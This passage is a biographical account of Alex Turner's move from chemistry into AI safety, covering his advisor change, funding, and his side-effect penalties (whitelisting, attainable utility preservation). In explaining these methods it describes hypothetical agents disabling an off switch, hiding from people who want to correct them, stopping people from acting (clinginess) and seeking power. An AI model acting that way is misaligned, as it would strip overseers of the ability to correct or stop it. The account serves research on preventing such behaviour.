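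In January 2018, Turner was curious about AI safety but assumed he would have to study for years before he could contribute. Then Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshop he attended, asked him why he was working on molecules. About a week later, he made himself think it through and concluded that if he did nothing, he would spend four more years on research he did not want to do.

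He suspected that his advisor would not support a change of subject. Leaving meant giving up a paid research post, with no promise of funding after the summer. He might have to abandon the doctorate or borrow tens of thousands of dollars to finish it. He also asked himself, "What if no professor is receptive to this kind of work?"

Any student who changes advisors faces most of these risks. Stanford University's *Resources for PhD Students Considering Changing Labs* warns that a student may not find a suitable new group and will have to start a new project. Turner also feared that nobody would take on his topic. He had to contradict an expert about whether the subject mattered, and he believed that most graduate students who do this are wrong.

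Turner suspected that his professor would refuse, but did not report being refused. A professor who was paying a student to do chemistry might have been unable to support any unrelated project. The case is therefore good evidence that the professor was unconvinced about alignment, but weaker evidence that the professor was unwilling to supervise it.

### From an application to a new advisor

CHAI advertised for interns with a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. Turner doubted that his mathematics was strong enough, and he had not yet read any results in AI safety. He applied anyway, mainly to find out what he needed to learn. He opened "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which was meant to give newcomers something to work on quickly, and chose the problem that interested him most, how to avoid side effects. After about twenty minutes he had an idea. He assumed that a beginner's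 idea would be either old or wrong, so he looked for flaws in it and wrote a program to test it.

CHAI accepted him while he was still worrying about his advisor. He then asked for advice from his university's confidential services, friends at the Center for Applied Rationality, and an email group that included safety researchers at universities and nonprofits. He also looked for people who disagreed with him. When he read a remark he disliked by Daniel Weld, one of the 2015 grantees, he went straight to Weld's interview. Finally, he imagined that a year had passed and the move had been a terrible mistake, and dealt with the few reasons he could think of why it might have failed.

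Turner says little about how he approached Tadepalli. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, written in 2022, he recalled that deciding he would "rather get expelled" than miss the CHAI internship gave him the courage to look for a new advisor. The internship probably also made it easier to find one, since Turner could offer a professor a defined project and a collaborator at Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was to supervise the summer's work with the new advisor.

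Oregon State may also have been a better place to ask than Turner feared. Thomas Dietterich, a professor there, had won a safety grant in 2015, and few departments had anyone with such a grant. Turner pointed out that support was spreading quickly among AI researchers and might soon be the majority position. He cited the 1,273 AI researchers who had signed the Asilomar principles, and the Müller and Bostrom survey, in which experts on average gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040. Neither figure is evidence that anyone would supervise a thesis, but Turner found someone willing to do so about five months after he first looked into the field.

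Two comments under the post describe easier conversations. In one, the other side argued against both the decision and alignment in general, but did not take the disagreement personally and "respected that it was my decision". The other comment is by a mathematics student who was about to intern at MIRI, and whose advisors knew nothing about AI and so had no real opinion on whether safety was important. A student who wanted permission rather than guidance could find such advisors easier to deal with than experts who doubted the work.

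### Paying for the change

Turner lost his research salary but did not have to leave. By his third year he was supporting himself as a teaching assistant, which left less time for research. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists a $30,000 grant to let him concentrate on his thesis. The fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, made the grant a year after he had to decide whether to change advisors.

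Even Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, thought research on limiting an AI's impact was very unlikely to lead to much progress on the central problems of alignment. He admired the way Turner had started doing research before mastering all the background, but he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, without endorsements from other researchers.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also supported Turner, according to the acknowledgements of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), and the National Science Foundation funded Tadepalli. Turner's later research therefore did not depend entirely on his advisor's grants.

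### Whitelisting

Designers cannot list everything a robot might damage. In his proposal to CHAI, Turner suggested listing the changes the robot is allowed to make and penalising all others. He called this method whitelisting and explained it in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), written under his forum name, TurnTrout.

The robot divides what it sees into objects and estimates what each one is. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.95 to an object being a vase and 0.05 to it being a heap of shards. It bumps into the table, and the two probabilities swap. Because 0.9 of the probability has moved from "vase" to "shards", the robot receives a penalty proportional to 0.9 unless that change is on the list of acceptable changes. Designers can build the list by showing the robot examples. Each entry allows a change in only one direction, so the robot may be free to mend a vase but not to break one.

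Turner tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. A standard Q-learning program broke more than 80 vases. With the whitelist, the program finished every level without breaking any, even with a reasonable amount of sensor noise.

He also described how the method fails. A robot could wipe a hard drive with a magnet without penalty, because the drive would still be a drive. The most serious fault is what he called clinginess. The robot incurs a penalty for forbidden changes no matter who makes them, so if breaking an egg is not on the list, it has a reason to stop people from making breakfast. It might even put objects in protective storage where nothing could ever happen to them.

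A commenter pointed out that Satinder Singh's group had just published a closely related method that also used whitelists. Turner replied that his version needed less information from the designers because they did not have to list every possible side effect in advance. A specialist advisor might have told him about such work before he wrote his proposal, though the other paper was so recent that the advisor could have missed it too.

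Another commenter, Abram, objected to the whole approach. He thought whitelisting might suit a cleaning robot but would fail for a superintelligence. He wanted to keep such work out of the alignment literature because the field could drift towards household robots and self-driving cars, and give people the false sense of security that Critch and Krueger later warned about. Turner answered that readers who came for the practical method would see where it failed and learn how deep the problem went. He was more worried that researchers on present-day systems would never hear about the long-term concerns. Abram later apologised for being harsh to a newcomer but still disliked Turner's claim that the method helped with short-term safety. His criticism came just after Turner had left an advisor who doubted the need to prepare for advanced agents.

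### Attainable utility preservation

In September 2018 Turner proposed a different method in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He then tested it with his two supervisors, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The robot tracks changes in what it could still achieve, rather than changes to objects. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder to reach, and one of those may be the goal the designers should have specified.

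The designers give the robot its task and a set of other goals, which a computer can generate at random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the robot could earn on the i-th of these goals if it took action a in situation s and then did its best, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty adds up how much the action changes each of these totals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

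The robot then maximises its ordinary reward R minus a share of this penalty:

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the result does not depend on the units of the random goals. The designers choose λ, and a higher value makes the robot more cautious.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a crate in the way. It can push the crate into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, or take a slightly longer path around it. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each route as a single action and uses three random goals. It sets λ to 0.67, the value in most of the paper's experiments.

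| | Do nothing | Push the crate | Go around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Attainable on goal A | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Attainable on goal B | 8 | 8 | 7.8 |
| Attainable on goal C | 2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Penalty | 0 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Penalty divided by scale (20) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

An ordinary robot pushes the crate because pushing scores 1.00 and going around scores 0.90. With the penalty, the robot goes around, although the designers never specified that crates matter. If they had set λ below about 0.23, it would still have pushed the crate.

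Pushing the crate makes goal C easier, and the robot is penalized for that too. The penalty covers gains in ability, even though designers do not usually mind them, because a robot that dodges a shutdown keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal. If the penalty covered only losses, the robot could hide from the people who wanted to correct it without being penalized.

Turner and colleagues used five small grid worlds, including a crate test from "AI Safety Gridworlds". Five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Turner later told Filan that a single random goal had worked in larger environments.

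The basic version failed a test with an off switch. The robot had two steps in which to disable the switch before it was turned off. It could do nothing in the first step and still disable the switch in the second, so waiting seemed to make little difference. With the paper's settings and a single goal of staying on, the robot would value disabling the switch immediately at 250 and waiting at 249. The penalty for disabling it immediately would therefore be 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off would have made the penalty 250. The remedy is to compare the action with doing nothing for several steps, which requires the robot to predict what will happen.

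Filan raised another difficulty, from a paper by Krakovna. A robot opens a door on its way out, and the wind will break a vase unless the robot closes the door. Because the vase would break if the robot did nothing from that point on, saving it counts as a change and incurs a penalty. Turner had no clean solution. By then he was also less hopeful about the method's use for very capable AI, because he expected competing companies to keep relaxing the limit on impact until one went too far.

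In his 2022 retrospective, he called attainable utility preservation "pointless for AGI alignment", though he was still proud of it. Other researchers have found it useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while a system runs to control how often bad outcomes occur over the long term.

### The thesis and the students who left no account

Turner finished his doctorate in May 2022 with the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022). The degree took six years, the usual length, even though he had spent nearly two of them on another subject. The first three chapters cover side effects, and the next two prove that, under certain conditions, most goals give an agent reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off. Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch were among his co-authors on the first of those two.

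Turner's thesis was much more open about the long-term danger than Krakovna's or Steinhardt's. He wrote in the introduction that he thought unaligned AI had about a 70 percent chance of wiping out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course. He later said he had fought to keep the thesis focused on such dangers, but he didn't say whom he had fought. He thanked Tadepalli for trusting him to pursue his own directions "even before their sense was apparent", and then took a postdoctoral position at CHAI.

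Turner called his 2018 post "one data point". If Tadepalli had turned him down, he might have gone back to chemistry or left with debts, and he would have had little reason to publish a guide for others. He also had well-connected friends to advise him and a place at Berkeley before he gave up his salary. A student who shared his interests but lacked those advantages could reasonably have decided not to ask, and would now look like any other graduate in computational chemistry.
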